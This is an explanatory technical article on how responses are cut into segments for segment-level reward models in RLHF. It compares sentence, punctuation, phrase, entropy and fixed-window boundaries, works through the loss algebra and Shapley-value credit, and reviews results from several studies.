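# Where to cut a response: segment boundaries for segment-level reward models in RLHF

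## Why a response is cut into segments before it is rewarded

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. Most reward models give one score to a finished response. A segment-level reward model scores each piece of it, so someone has to choose a boundary rule, the procedure that decides where one piece ends and the next begins. Researchers have tried sentences, phrases, places where a model is uncertain what comes next, and blocks of a fixed number of tokens. (A token is the word or word fragment that a language model emits at each step.)

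RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. RLHF covers qualities like tone and helpfulness, which no program can check. It relies on people's preferences, which they usually give for whole responses.

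### Learning from comparisons

The basic unit of data is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking which was better as a whole. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so they asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations instead. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the training code broke each ranking into pairs. The labels are noisy; two InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

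The reward model typically begins as a copy of the starting model, which is a language model already fine-tuned on example answers. Its builders replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then train it with the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one preference pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^w) - r_\phi(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

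Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ the preferred response, $y^l$ the rejected response, and $r_\phi$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person prefers $y^w$. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If $y^w$ scores 1 higher than $y^l$, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because only the differences between scores matter.

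Next comes the policy, the language model that reinforcement learning will change. It also begins as a copy of the starting model, and training aims to maximise, on average over prompts and sampled responses,

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The reward model has only trained on text of a certain kind, and its scores mean little far outside that range. Ziegler and colleagues expected a policy without the penalty to produce incoherent text that scores well.

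Most studies of segment rewards use proximal policy optimization (PPO) to maximise reward. In each round, the policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is how much better or worse the outcome is than that estimate. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. To keep any single batch from moving the policy far, a change stops improving PPO's objective once the ratio of the token's new to old probability leaves a narrow band around 1.

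### One score for several hundred tokens

Language models write token by token and receive a score when they have finished. In the standard set-up, described in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the last token receives the whole reward and each earlier token receives only its share of the drift penalty. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a sparse reward; a dense reward arrives at many steps. Hundreds of tokens can come before a sparse reward. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), policies trained from one small model under four reward schemes averaged between 533 and 671 tokens per response on a set of hard user queries.

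Suppose a 600-token response gives the right explanation in its first sentence and invents a citation in its fifth, and the reward model returns 0.4. That score doesn't show where the error is. Working out which parts of a response earned or lost the reward is the problem of credit assignment. In PPO, the value function is supposed to handle this by lowering its estimate of the expected reward at the fifth sentence. Zhang (2026) calls this implicit credit assignment in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, and notes that researchers still dispute how good those estimates are. GRPO, a newer algorithm, has no value function and gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces or discourages the invented citation and the sound explanation together. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and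 colleagues (2026) start from this shared advantage and try to divide it better, so researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026.

A policy can still learn from sparse reward. Over enough samples, responses with invented citations will score lower on average than responses without them, and the policy will shift. But this takes more data, and training is less stable. The update sums one term per token, each multiplied by the same final score, so every token that didn't affect the outcome adds noise. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, argue from this that treating tokens in groups of $n$, which divides the number of decisions by $n$, should reduce the variance of the update.

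Rewarding every token is the obvious remedy, but a token can be too small to judge on its own. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used token-level rewards in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* to address a "granularity mismatch" between people, who judge sequences, and the model, which trains on tokens. Yin and colleagues list "Brit", "cod" and "redd" among the tokens of Llama 3.1, a widely used open model. Whether "Brit" was a good choice depends on what follows, which the usual reward model can't use because it processes text from left to right. Chai and colleagues make a similar point with "Big Apple", where neither word alone refers to New York.

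Scoring every token may also cause a statistical problem. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single noisy label per response can't support a separate score for each token, and that dividing too finely amplifies the noise.

Token rewards do better in experiments than these arguments would suggest. When Yin and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, token rewards achieved a length-controlled win rate of 23.8%, against 21.2% for a whole-response reward model. (Length control adjusts for the advantage that longer answers tend to have.) With the smaller Phi-3-mini, the two were nearly level on that benchmark, and token rewards did worse on the set of hard queries, 27.2% to 31.3%. Rewards for segments of intermediate size beat both in each of these comparisons. Dense reward therefore seems to help even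 with a poor unit, though not reliably, so there is room for a better unit.

### What a segment-level reward model learns

A segment is a run of consecutive tokens that receives one reward. In the notation of Yin and colleagues, a boundary rule splits response $y$ into segments $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}$, where $T$ varies from one response to the next. The reward model scores each segment in context, meaning given the prompt and all earlier segments, $s_t = [x, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}]$. An aggregation function $f$ combines these into one score for the response:

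$$e_\phi(x,y) = f\big(r_\phi(s_0,a_0), \dots, r_\phi(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\big)$$

Training then uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as before, with $e_\phi$ in place of the single score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(e_\phi(x,y^w) - e_\phi(x,y^l)\big)$$

A segment-level reward model is an ordinary whole-response reward model if the whole response is one segment, and a token-level one if every token is a segment.

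Researchers learned small rewards from comparisons of larger units before anyone applied the idea to language models. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted a reward for every time step so that the sums over the two clips predicted which one people chose. With text, the choice of $f$, the function that combines the small rewards, needs more care. Yang and colleagues point out that if all the small rewards are positive, their sum grows with length and the model tends to rank longer responses higher. They suggest the mean as one alternative, and a soft maximum for tasks where the quality of a response depends mostly on one key token. Yin and colleagues chose the mean after looking through their data. Another option is to learn a weight for each small reward.

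The method uses no segment labels, unlike a process reward model, which scores the steps of a reasoning solution and usually trains on a label for each step. One preference pair does little to determine the segment scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose the preferred response has segment scores of 0.2, 1.4 and 0.5, and the other response has 0.3 and 0.1. The means are 0.7 and 0.2, so the gap is 0.5 and the predicted preference is 62%. The loss would be the same if all three segments of the preferred response scored 0.7. With the mean as $f$, the loss also pushes those three scores upward by the same amount.

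The model can therefore learn differences between segments only from patterns across many pairs. If direct answers often appear in preferred responses and stock apologies in rejected ones, the model can learn to score direct answers high and apologies low. But if the boundary rule always puts the apology and the answer in the same segment, they share a score, and training never requires the model to tell them apart. By choosing a boundary rule, the builder is in effect assuming, before training, which pieces of text have a value of their own.

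### Two jobs for one boundary

A segment boundary can mark where the reward model outputs a score, where the policy update assigns credit, or both. Published studies combine these two uses differently.

Yin and colleagues use the same segments in the reward model and the policy update. Their reward model scores each segment, and the policy update divides that score evenly among the segment's tokens. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) also changes both the reward model and the policy update, using sentences as segments. Chai and colleagues change only the policy update. Their reward model scores whole responses as usual, while PPO treats each group of tokens as a single decision, called a macro action, with one advantage and one clipped probability ratio. Chen and colleagues also keep an ordinary reward model, but they divide its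 single score among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence.

| Study | Where the reward model gives a score | Where the policy update gets credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard RLHF | Once, at the end | Last token |
| Chai and colleagues | Once, at the end | Each macro action, as one decision |
| Chen and colleagues | Once, at the end | Sentences, then tokens within them |
| *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* | Each sentence | Last token of each sentence |
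| Yin and colleagues | Each segment | Every token, in equal shares of its segment's score |

When macro actions speed up training, that is evidence about the effect of grouping tokens in the update, but not about how the same cuts would affect a reward model, because no reward model in that experiment used them.

### One response, five ways to cut it

A model might answer the question "Why do trees change colour?" with this two-sentence response: "Leaves turn yellow in autumn, when chlorophyll breaks down. Other pigments then show through." The response has 17 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one, though a real tokenizer would probably split "chlorophyll".

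| Boundary rule | The cuts | Segments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | Leaves turn yellow in autumn, when chlorophyll breaks down. / Other pigments then show through. | 2 |
| Punctuation, commas included | Leaves turn yellow in autumn, / when chlorophyll breaks down. / Other pigments then show through. | 3 |
| Phrase or short clause | Leaves / turn yellow / in autumn, / when chlorophyll breaks down. / Other pigments / then show through. | 6 |
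| Four-token window | Leaves turn yellow in / autumn, when chlorophyll / breaks down. Other / pigments then show through / . | 5 |
| Entropy spike | Leaves turn / yellow in autumn, / when chlorophyll breaks down. / Other pigments then show through. | 4 |

The phrase cuts were made by hand, and a parser with a different size limit would give a different number of segments. The last row uses predictive entropy, which measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. A token starts a new segment when its entropy exceeds 1.75, the cutoff that Yin and colleagues used in their main experiments. The entropies here are invented for illustration: 2.1 at "yellow" (the leaves might have turned red or brown), 1.9 at "when", 2.4 at "Other", and less than 1.75 at every other token after the first.

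The clause "when chlorophyll breaks down" answers the question. Under the sentence rule, it shares a score with the six tokens before it. The punctuation, phrase and entropy rules each give it its own segment, but if $f$ is the mean, its weight in the response's score is a third, a sixth and a quarter respectively. The four-token window splits it between two segments, one of which continues into the next sentence. The full stop left over at the end of that row counts for a fifth of the response's score.

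## Cutting at sentences and punctuation

The sentence rule is the easiest of these to justify. A sentence usually makes a complete claim or suggestion, so a reader can judge whether it is true, helpful or relevant without reading the next one. The reward model also has something complete to score at the end of a sentence, whereas a token such as "Brit" can be only part of a word.

Wenjie Qiu and colleagues ran the main test of sentence rewards learned from preferences, in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*. They compare the task to assessing an essay, which people judge piece by piece, often one or a few sentences at a time, before combining those judgments.

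### How well people judge single sentences

Researchers who check facts in machine-written text have often asked people for judgments of this kind. For *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), annotators labelled 1,908 sentences from synthetic Wikipedia articles as accurate, partly wrong or wholly wrong. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) gives their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.595 with three labels and 0.748 with two, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), pairs of native speakers compared an original sentence with an edited version and labelled the kind of error in the edit. Kappa was 0.748 in English, 0.719 in Arabic and 0.805 in Turkish.

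These are judgments of truth, only one of the things people weigh when they prefer a response. The lower agreement with three labels may also reflect a weakness of the sentence as a unit. People agree fairly well on whether a sentence contains an error but less well on how wrong it is, probably because many sentences are partly right. In *FActScore* (2023), 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. *FActScore* therefore breaks sentences into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that this avoids subjective labels of partial support.

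Annotators sometimes agree more when they label much smaller units. In *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), they agreed more on which tokens of a translation were wrong than on what share of each sentence was wrong. Translation may be a special case, because annotators can compare each word with a source text. The best unit may also depend on the kind of fault. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, annotators marked false statements by the sentence but irrelevant ones by the sub-sentence.

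People who want units smaller than a sentence sometimes still split the response into sentences first. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) does this before extracting atomic claims. When ChatGPT extracted claims from a whole response, it tended to lose or invent information, but it did much better when given a single sentence.

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Math and Code* that a response to a factual question can earn a positive reward overall and still contain false sentences, which is a reason to reward sentences separately. Their method, CorVer, uses no preference data. A small model extracts a subject and an object from each sentence, and a search of Wikipedia counts how often the two occur close together. A sentence earns −0.2 if the count is zero and +0.1 if it is at least 20. The counts are a rough guide to truth. In a manual audit of 700 sentences, 24% of those with a count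 of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more.

Policies trained on these rewards and a reward for a correct final answer were the most accurate in 17 of 20 comparisons with four other methods. The closest competitor also rewarded sentences, so these results don't show whether sentences work better than smaller or larger units. CorVer keeps only the first valid pair it finds in each sentence, so it doesn't separately check a second claim in the same sentence.

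### Finding where a sentence ends

A full stop can mark a decimal, an abbreviation, the end of a sentence, or an abbreviation that also ends a sentence, as Palmer (1994) noted in *SATZ*. Most systems of the time distinguished these uses with hand-written rules, which Palmer called brittle and hard to adapt to new kinds of text or other languages. Chatbot responses are even harder to split into sentences because they mix prose with code and mathematics. For example, "Version 3.5 calls np.mean(x), e.g. on line 2." contains five full stops, but only the last one ends the sentence.

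Qiu and colleagues rejected punctuation rules for these reasons. They instead used SaT, a learned splitter from *Segment Any Text* (Frohmann, Sterner and colleagues, 2024) built for text with missing or unreliable punctuation. SaT is a small neural network trained on web text in 85 languages to predict where the next line break would come. A line break usually ends a paragraph, and the end of a paragraph is nearly always the end of a sentence, so the network learns what sentence endings look like without any sentence labels. Lowering the probability threshold for counting a token as a boundary then splits the text into sentences instead of paragraphs.

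To keep SaT from depending on punctuation and capital letters, Frohmann and colleagues removed them all from a tenth of the training samples. SaT bases each decision on the preceding text and up to 48 tokens of what follows, and it doesn't need the language to be specified.

On clean English text, SaT is only slightly better than NLTK, a standard tool that works from punctuation. SaT's F1 score, which balances missed boundaries against false ones, was 93.6, compared with 92.2 for NLTK. PySBD, which relies on hand-written rules, scored 69.6. SaT's advantage is much larger on passages that switch between two languages and have no punctuation or capitals. A larger version of SaT scored 48.2 on average on these passages, compared with 12.2 for spaCy's parser.

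Frohmann and colleagues tested SaT on corpora that included news, subtitles, talks, tweets, legal documents and song lyrics, but no code or mathematics. SaT may well beat punctuation rules on code and mathematics, but they didn't measure it.

Careful rules are still an option for finding sentence boundaries. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026), a paper on making reward models more efficient through compression, blanks out code, mathematics and markup before it looks for sentences. Its rules then allow for decimals, ellipses and abbreviations. The base penalty for a cut is −3 at the end of a sentence, 2 between ordinary words, and 8 where the cut would detach a punctuation mark.

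### A sentence's reward as a difference

Once the sentences are known, the simplest way to score one is to take the reward model's output at its last token. But the model's internal state at that token depends on everything before it, so the output is a score for the response so far. Qiu and colleagues wanted a score for the sentence alone, and they subtract. Write $R_i$ for the output after sentence $c_i$, and $R_0$ for the output after the prompt $x$ alone:

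$$R_i = r_\phi(x, c_1, \dots, c_i), \qquad \hat r(c_i) = R_i - R_{i-1}$$

A sentence's reward is therefore the change it makes to the running score. Suppose the prompt scores 0.1 and the running scores after three successive sentences are 0.8, 0.5 and 1.1. The sentence rewards are then 0.7, −0.3 and 0.6. The second sentence made the response worse, which would be hard to see from its running score of 0.5 alone.

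As the aggregation function, Qiu and colleagues use a weighted sum:

$$e_\phi(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \hat r(c_i)$$

The obvious choice is to give every sentence the same weight $w$. But then the differences cancel:

$$e_\phi(x,y) = w\big[(R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1) + \dots + (R_n - R_{n-1})\big] = w\,(R_n - R_0)$$

Each running score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the example, 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.0, which is just 1.1 − 0.1. The Bradley–Terry loss then compares two responses to the same prompt, so $R_0$ cancels as well:

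$$e_\phi(x,y^w) - e_\phi(x,y^l) = w\,\big(R_n^w - R_m^l\big)$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of sentences in the two responses. Only the gap between the scores for the two finished responses remains, which is what an ordinary whole-response reward model trains on. The loss contains no score from any boundary inside a response, so the scores for finished responses would train in the same way whether the cuts came at every sentence, every comma or every tenth token.

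This assumes that $w$ is the same constant for every response. With a strict mean, $w$ is $1/n$, so the number of sentences matters. Suppose a two-sentence response ends 1.0 above the score for the prompt, and a five-sentence response ends 1.5 above it. Their means are 0.5 and 0.3, so the shorter response ranks higher. Moving a boundary without changing the number of sentences would still not affect the mean.

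### Learned weights for sentences

For the boundaries to matter, the weights have to differ within a response. Qiu and colleagues let the model learn them with an attention mechanism:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q_n^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(q_n^\top k_j)}$$

Extra output layers, trained along with the reward, compute $q_n$ from the complete response and $k_i$ from the response up to the end of sentence $i$. The idea is to give a sentence more weight if the text up to and including it is close in meaning to the full response. Taken literally, this would favour the last sentence, since the text up to that point is the full response, but the training data can lead the model to give other sentences more weight.

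Rearranging the weighted sum shows what unequal weights do:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i (R_i - R_{i-1}) = w_n R_n - w_1 R_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (w_i - w_{i+1})\, R_i$$

The score at a boundary inside the response now counts, but only to the extent that the sentences on either side have different weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the three sentences above contribute 0.35, −0.06 and 0.18, and the response scores 0.47.

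Qiu and colleagues also train the policy on those weighted rewards. They use Reinforce++, which keeps PPO's clipped update but computes advantages from the rewards without a value function. Each sentence's reward arrives at its last token, and every token gets credit for its own sentence and all later ones. Without the drift penalty, tokens in the first sentence of the example receive 0.47, those in the second 0.12 and those in the third 0.18. A single reward at the end would have given all of them 0.47.

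The reward model trains on text with a special marker after each sentence, but the policy doesn't write these markers. So during reinforcement learning, SaT finds the last character of each sentence, and the reward goes to the token that contains it.

### Results for sentence rewards

The reward model in these experiments started as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and was trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts with two responses each. Its preference labels come from AI feedback, so the experiments don't directly test whether people judge responses sentence by sentence. The whole-response and token-level models used the same data and settings.

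Qiu and colleagues tested the three models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score.

| RewardBench category | Whole-response model | Token-level model | Sentence-level model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 92.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Chat-Hard | 61.0 | 55.7 | 61.8 |
| Safety | 77.0 | 70.7 | 77.2 |
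| Reasoning | 81.8 | 84.4 | 88.9 |
| Average | 78.0 | 76.4 | 80.7 |

The sentence model beat the whole-response model by 2.7 points on average. About two-thirds of that gain comes from the reasoning category, where the sentence model beat the whole-response model by 7.1 points and the token model by 4.5. On safety it led by only 0.2 points. The reasoning pairs consist of mathematics and code, which SaT's own tests did not include, so the "sentences" in this category may often have been steps of a solution or lines of a program.

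A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy, so Qiu and colleagues tested the policies too. They trained them from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using about 21,000 prompts from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared the policies' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts head to head.

| Opponent of the sentence-reward policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
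| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Policy with whole-response reward | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Policy with token reward | 53.4% | 62.8% |

Sentence-level reward wins 58.5% of comparisons against whole-response reward, but only 51.4% after controlling for length. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is nearly two points, so 51.4% is hard to tell from a draw. Against token-level reward, controlling for length raises the sentence-level win rate.

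Best-of-N sampling tests a reward model without reinforcement learning by having it pick one of N responses from a fixed language model. The sentence model's picks also won more often than those of the other two models at every N from 2 to 32, and at 32 the lead was more than five percentage points. The win rates are not adjusted for length, so a preference for longer answers could account for some of the lead.

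### What the gains depend on

Qiu and colleagues then tested two changes to their method, separately and together. One replaced the differences with the model's plain output at the end of each sentence, and the other replaced the learned weights with a mean. The win rates in the last column are against the policy from the full method, which by definition scores 50%.

| Score for a sentence | How scores combine | RewardBench accuracy | Win rate |
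| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain output | Mean | 78.09% | 40.10% |
| Difference | Mean | 78.00% | 24.80% |
| Plain output | Learned weights | 79.80% | 47.10% |
| Difference | Learned weights | 80.72% | 50.00% |

Cutting responses into sentences did not help on its own. With plain outputs and a mean, the policy won 40.10% of the time, compared with a reported 44.0% for the policy trained with whole-response reward. The 44.0% doesn't quite fit the main result, in which that policy lost to the full method 58.5% of the time. That would leave 41.5% unless there were ties, but the sentence version is lower than either figure. Most of the improvement from there comes from the learned weights, which add 7 points to the win rate even with plain outputs.

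The second row fits the algebra above. Differences with a mean gave 78.00% accuracy, the same as the whole-response model, as expected if the weight is constant. If the scores at inner boundaries did not affect the loss, they were never trained to be good rewards for single sentences. The policy was still trained with their differences as rewards, which would explain why it did so badly.

The quality of the splitter mattered too. The main experiments used the three-layer version of SaT. A policy trained with the one-layer version won only 39.01% of comparisons against the policy trained with the three-layer version. That is below both figures for whole-response reward, so a poor splitter was enough to cancel the gain from splitting at sentences. Using nine layers instead of three gave a win rate of 50.06%, which is no real improvement, and lengthened reinforcement learning from 2.18 hours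 to 2.61.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the one-layer result to poor segmentation, which is the natural explanation. The result is some of the better evidence that boundary position matters. But a weak splitter may also produce a different number of segments, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of boundary position from that of segment count.

### When commas count as boundaries

A second experiment seems to show the opposite. Yin and colleagues compared their own method, which cuts where a model is uncertain what comes next, with several baselines, including a "sentence" rule. On AlpacaEval 2.0, sentence rewards had a length-controlled win rate of 25.56%, compared with 27.05% for whole-response reward and 31.05% for their own segments. They concluded that finer rewards don't always help, and counted sentence rewards among the failures.

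Their rule didn't produce sentences in the ordinary sense, however. It cut at full stops, question marks, exclamation marks and ellipses, but also at commas, colons, semicolons and line breaks, along with the equivalents in other languages. Take the invented sentence "In 2019, she moved to Lyon, Nantes, and then Lille: all for work." A sentence splitter should leave it whole, but this rule makes five segments:

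In 2019, / she moved to Lyon, / Nantes, / and then Lille: / all for work.

Some of these segments are clauses, but others are fragments such as "Nantes," which is neither right nor wrong by itself. The argument that a sentence is complete enough to judge doesn't apply to these fragments. Yin and colleagues average the segment scores, so "Nantes," and "she moved to Lyon," count equally. A response with many lists would get much of its score from such fragments.

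The two studies differ in nearly everything else as well.

| | Qiu and colleagues | Yin and colleagues, "sentence" rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts | Sentence ends found by SaT | Seven punctuation marks and line breaks |
| Score for a segment | Difference between running scores | Plain output |
| How scores combine | Learned weights | Mean |
| Reward model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion |
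| Policy | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | Preference-700K, a mix of public datasets |
| Opponent on AlpacaEval | Policy with whole-response reward | The benchmark's reference answers |

Qiu and colleagues also used plain outputs with a mean, but on proper sentences, and this combination did worse than whole-response reward. The commas may therefore explain only part of the poor result, or none of it. Neither study tried both kinds of cut with the same reward model, so the effect of the commas alone is unknown.

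The two studies' results are also closer than they first appear. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, sentence rewards beat whole-response reward on every measure without length control: 32.92% to 29.07% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 32.8% to 31.3% on the hard user queries of Arena-Hard, and 7.51 to 7.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. They lost only on the length-controlled measure, because their answers were longer. Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a clear win that almost disappeared under length control. After that adjustment, the result was 1.4 points above an even split in Qiu's study and 1.5 points below whole-response reward in Yin's. With 805 prompts, either difference could be noise.

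## Cutting at phrases, clauses and other units of judgment

A sentence may be the right unit for judging truth but not for judging relevance or completeness. A useful sentence can contain an irrelevant clause, and missing information can't be located in any segment. Some researchers have therefore chosen a different unit for each kind of judgment. Others cut where a phrase or clause ends.

### A separate unit for each kind of error

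Zeqiu Wu and colleagues took the first approach in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Their main task was answering ambiguous factual questions from a set of Wikipedia passages. They fine-tuned T5-large, an older language model, on 1,000 example answers, then asked annotators to mark errors in its answers to 2,853 other questions. The annotators could highlight a span of any length as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or as false or unverifiable. They also noted information in the passages that the answer should have included.

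Two annotators labelled the same 300 examples and rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed much more often on whether a larger unit contained an error. The rate was 83% of sub-sentences for irrelevance and repetition, 92% of sentences for factual errors, and 85% of whole responses for missing information. Wu and colleagues chose their three units on this basis. They gave no figures for other pairings of error type and unit, such as irrelevance in whole sentences, so the percentages don't show that these units are the best ones.

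To get sub-sentences, they split each response into sentences with spaCy, a language-processing tool, and then cut at every comma and semicolon. This is close to the punctuation rule that did poorly for Yin and colleagues, but here the reward model had an error label for each piece.

Each kind of error had its own reward model. Two of them classified segments and placed a reward at each segment's last token, +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The third gave the finished response one score for completeness. PPO then maximised a weighted sum of the three rewards, minus the usual drift penalty. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary whole-response reward model on the same annotators' preferences between pairs of responses.

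| Policy | Sub-sentences free of relevance errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Whole-response preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Three separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

The three reward models produced these scores, which favours the policy trained with them. People who checked 200 examples also found fewer errors of each kind from that policy than from the one trained with preference reward. Overall, they rated it better on 61 examples (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest, but that gap could easily be chance.

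Collecting either the detailed labels or preferences took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per question, whereas writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. But the answers were short, and annotators had passages to check them against. Marking every error in a 600-token response to an open-ended request would presumably take longer.

### Splitting the criteria or splitting the text

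Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish dividing the text into smaller pieces from dividing the judgment into separate criteria. Wu and colleagues did both in their question-answering experiment, so the experiment can't show how much the choice of unit contributed to the result.

Separate criteria may have helped without cutting responses into segments. The completeness model, which scored whole responses, picked the better of two responses 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Wu and colleagues built the completeness pairs automatically from corrected answers, and those labels may be less noisy than people's overall preferences.

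The criteria also conflict. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became about three-quarters longer, because the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. An overall preference label merges all these judgments into one.

Their other experiment, on reducing toxic language, does isolate the effect of where the text is cut. Both versions used the same automatic toxicity detector, but one scored the finished text and the other rewarded each sentence for how much it lowered the running toxicity score. (Qiu and colleagues later used the same kind of score difference.) The most toxic of four outputs per prompt had an average toxicity of 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The text was also more fluent with sentence rewards. Outputs had at most 48 tokens, so this is evidence for sentence rewards on very short texts. Wu and colleagues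 didn't try a unit smaller than the sentence.

### Dividing one score among phrases

A constituency parser can find small units without asking annotators to mark them. It arranges a sentence as a tree, in which words join into phrases and phrases into clauses. Chai and colleagues use such trees to group tokens into macro actions. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to divide the score from an existing whole-response reward model.

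They treat the pieces of a response as players in a cooperative game and pay each one its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. A piece's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score, over every order in which the pieces could join. For a response with $N$ pieces, piece $u_i$ receives

$$SV_{u_i} = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{P} \setminus \{u_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{u_i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

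Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all pieces, $S$ is any set of pieces without $u_i$, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for the response with only the pieces in $S$. The score is zero when there are no pieces. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the pieces in which exactly those in $S$ come before $u_i$.

Take an invented film review, "Despite a slow start, the film is superb." A parser would find three phrases directly under the sentence: "Despite a slow start", "the film" and "is superb". Suppose the reward model gives these scores:

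| Phrases present | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Despite a slow start | −0.6 |
| the film | 0.0 |
| is superb | 0.8 |
| Despite a slow start + the film | −0.6 |
| Despite a slow start + is superb | 0.4 |
| the film + is superb | 1.2 |
| All three | 0.8 |

Three phrases can join in six orders. "Start", "film" and "superb" stand for the three phrases below. Each row gives what a phrase adds when it joins.

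| Order of joining | Start | Film | Superb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start, film, superb | −0.6 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Start, superb, film | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Film, start, superb | −0.6 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Film, superb, start | −0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Superb, start, film | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Superb, film, start | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.5** | **0.2** | **1.1** |

The three values add up to 0.8, the score for the full sentence. During training, the model receives each phrase's value as a reward at the phrase's last token. In two of their three tasks, Cao and colleagues kept a fifth of the original score as a reward at the end of the response.

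The values always add up to the original score, so a response earns the same total however the builder cuts it. Cao and colleagues use this to prove that the best possible policy is the same as with a single final reward, although the boundaries can still affect how quickly and how well a policy learns in practice. A reward model trained on segments has no such guarantee, because a different cut can change which of two responses it ranks higher.

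### Why longer responses get larger pieces

An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of pieces, and $N$ pieces have $2^N$ subsets. Three phrases need only eight scores, but a 53-token summary split into single tokens would need about nine quadrillion. Cao and colleagues therefore approximate with Owen values, which arrange the pieces in nested groups. To value a piece, the method tries different combinations within that piece's group but includes or leaves out every other group as a whole. The number of scores grows roughly as $N^2$.

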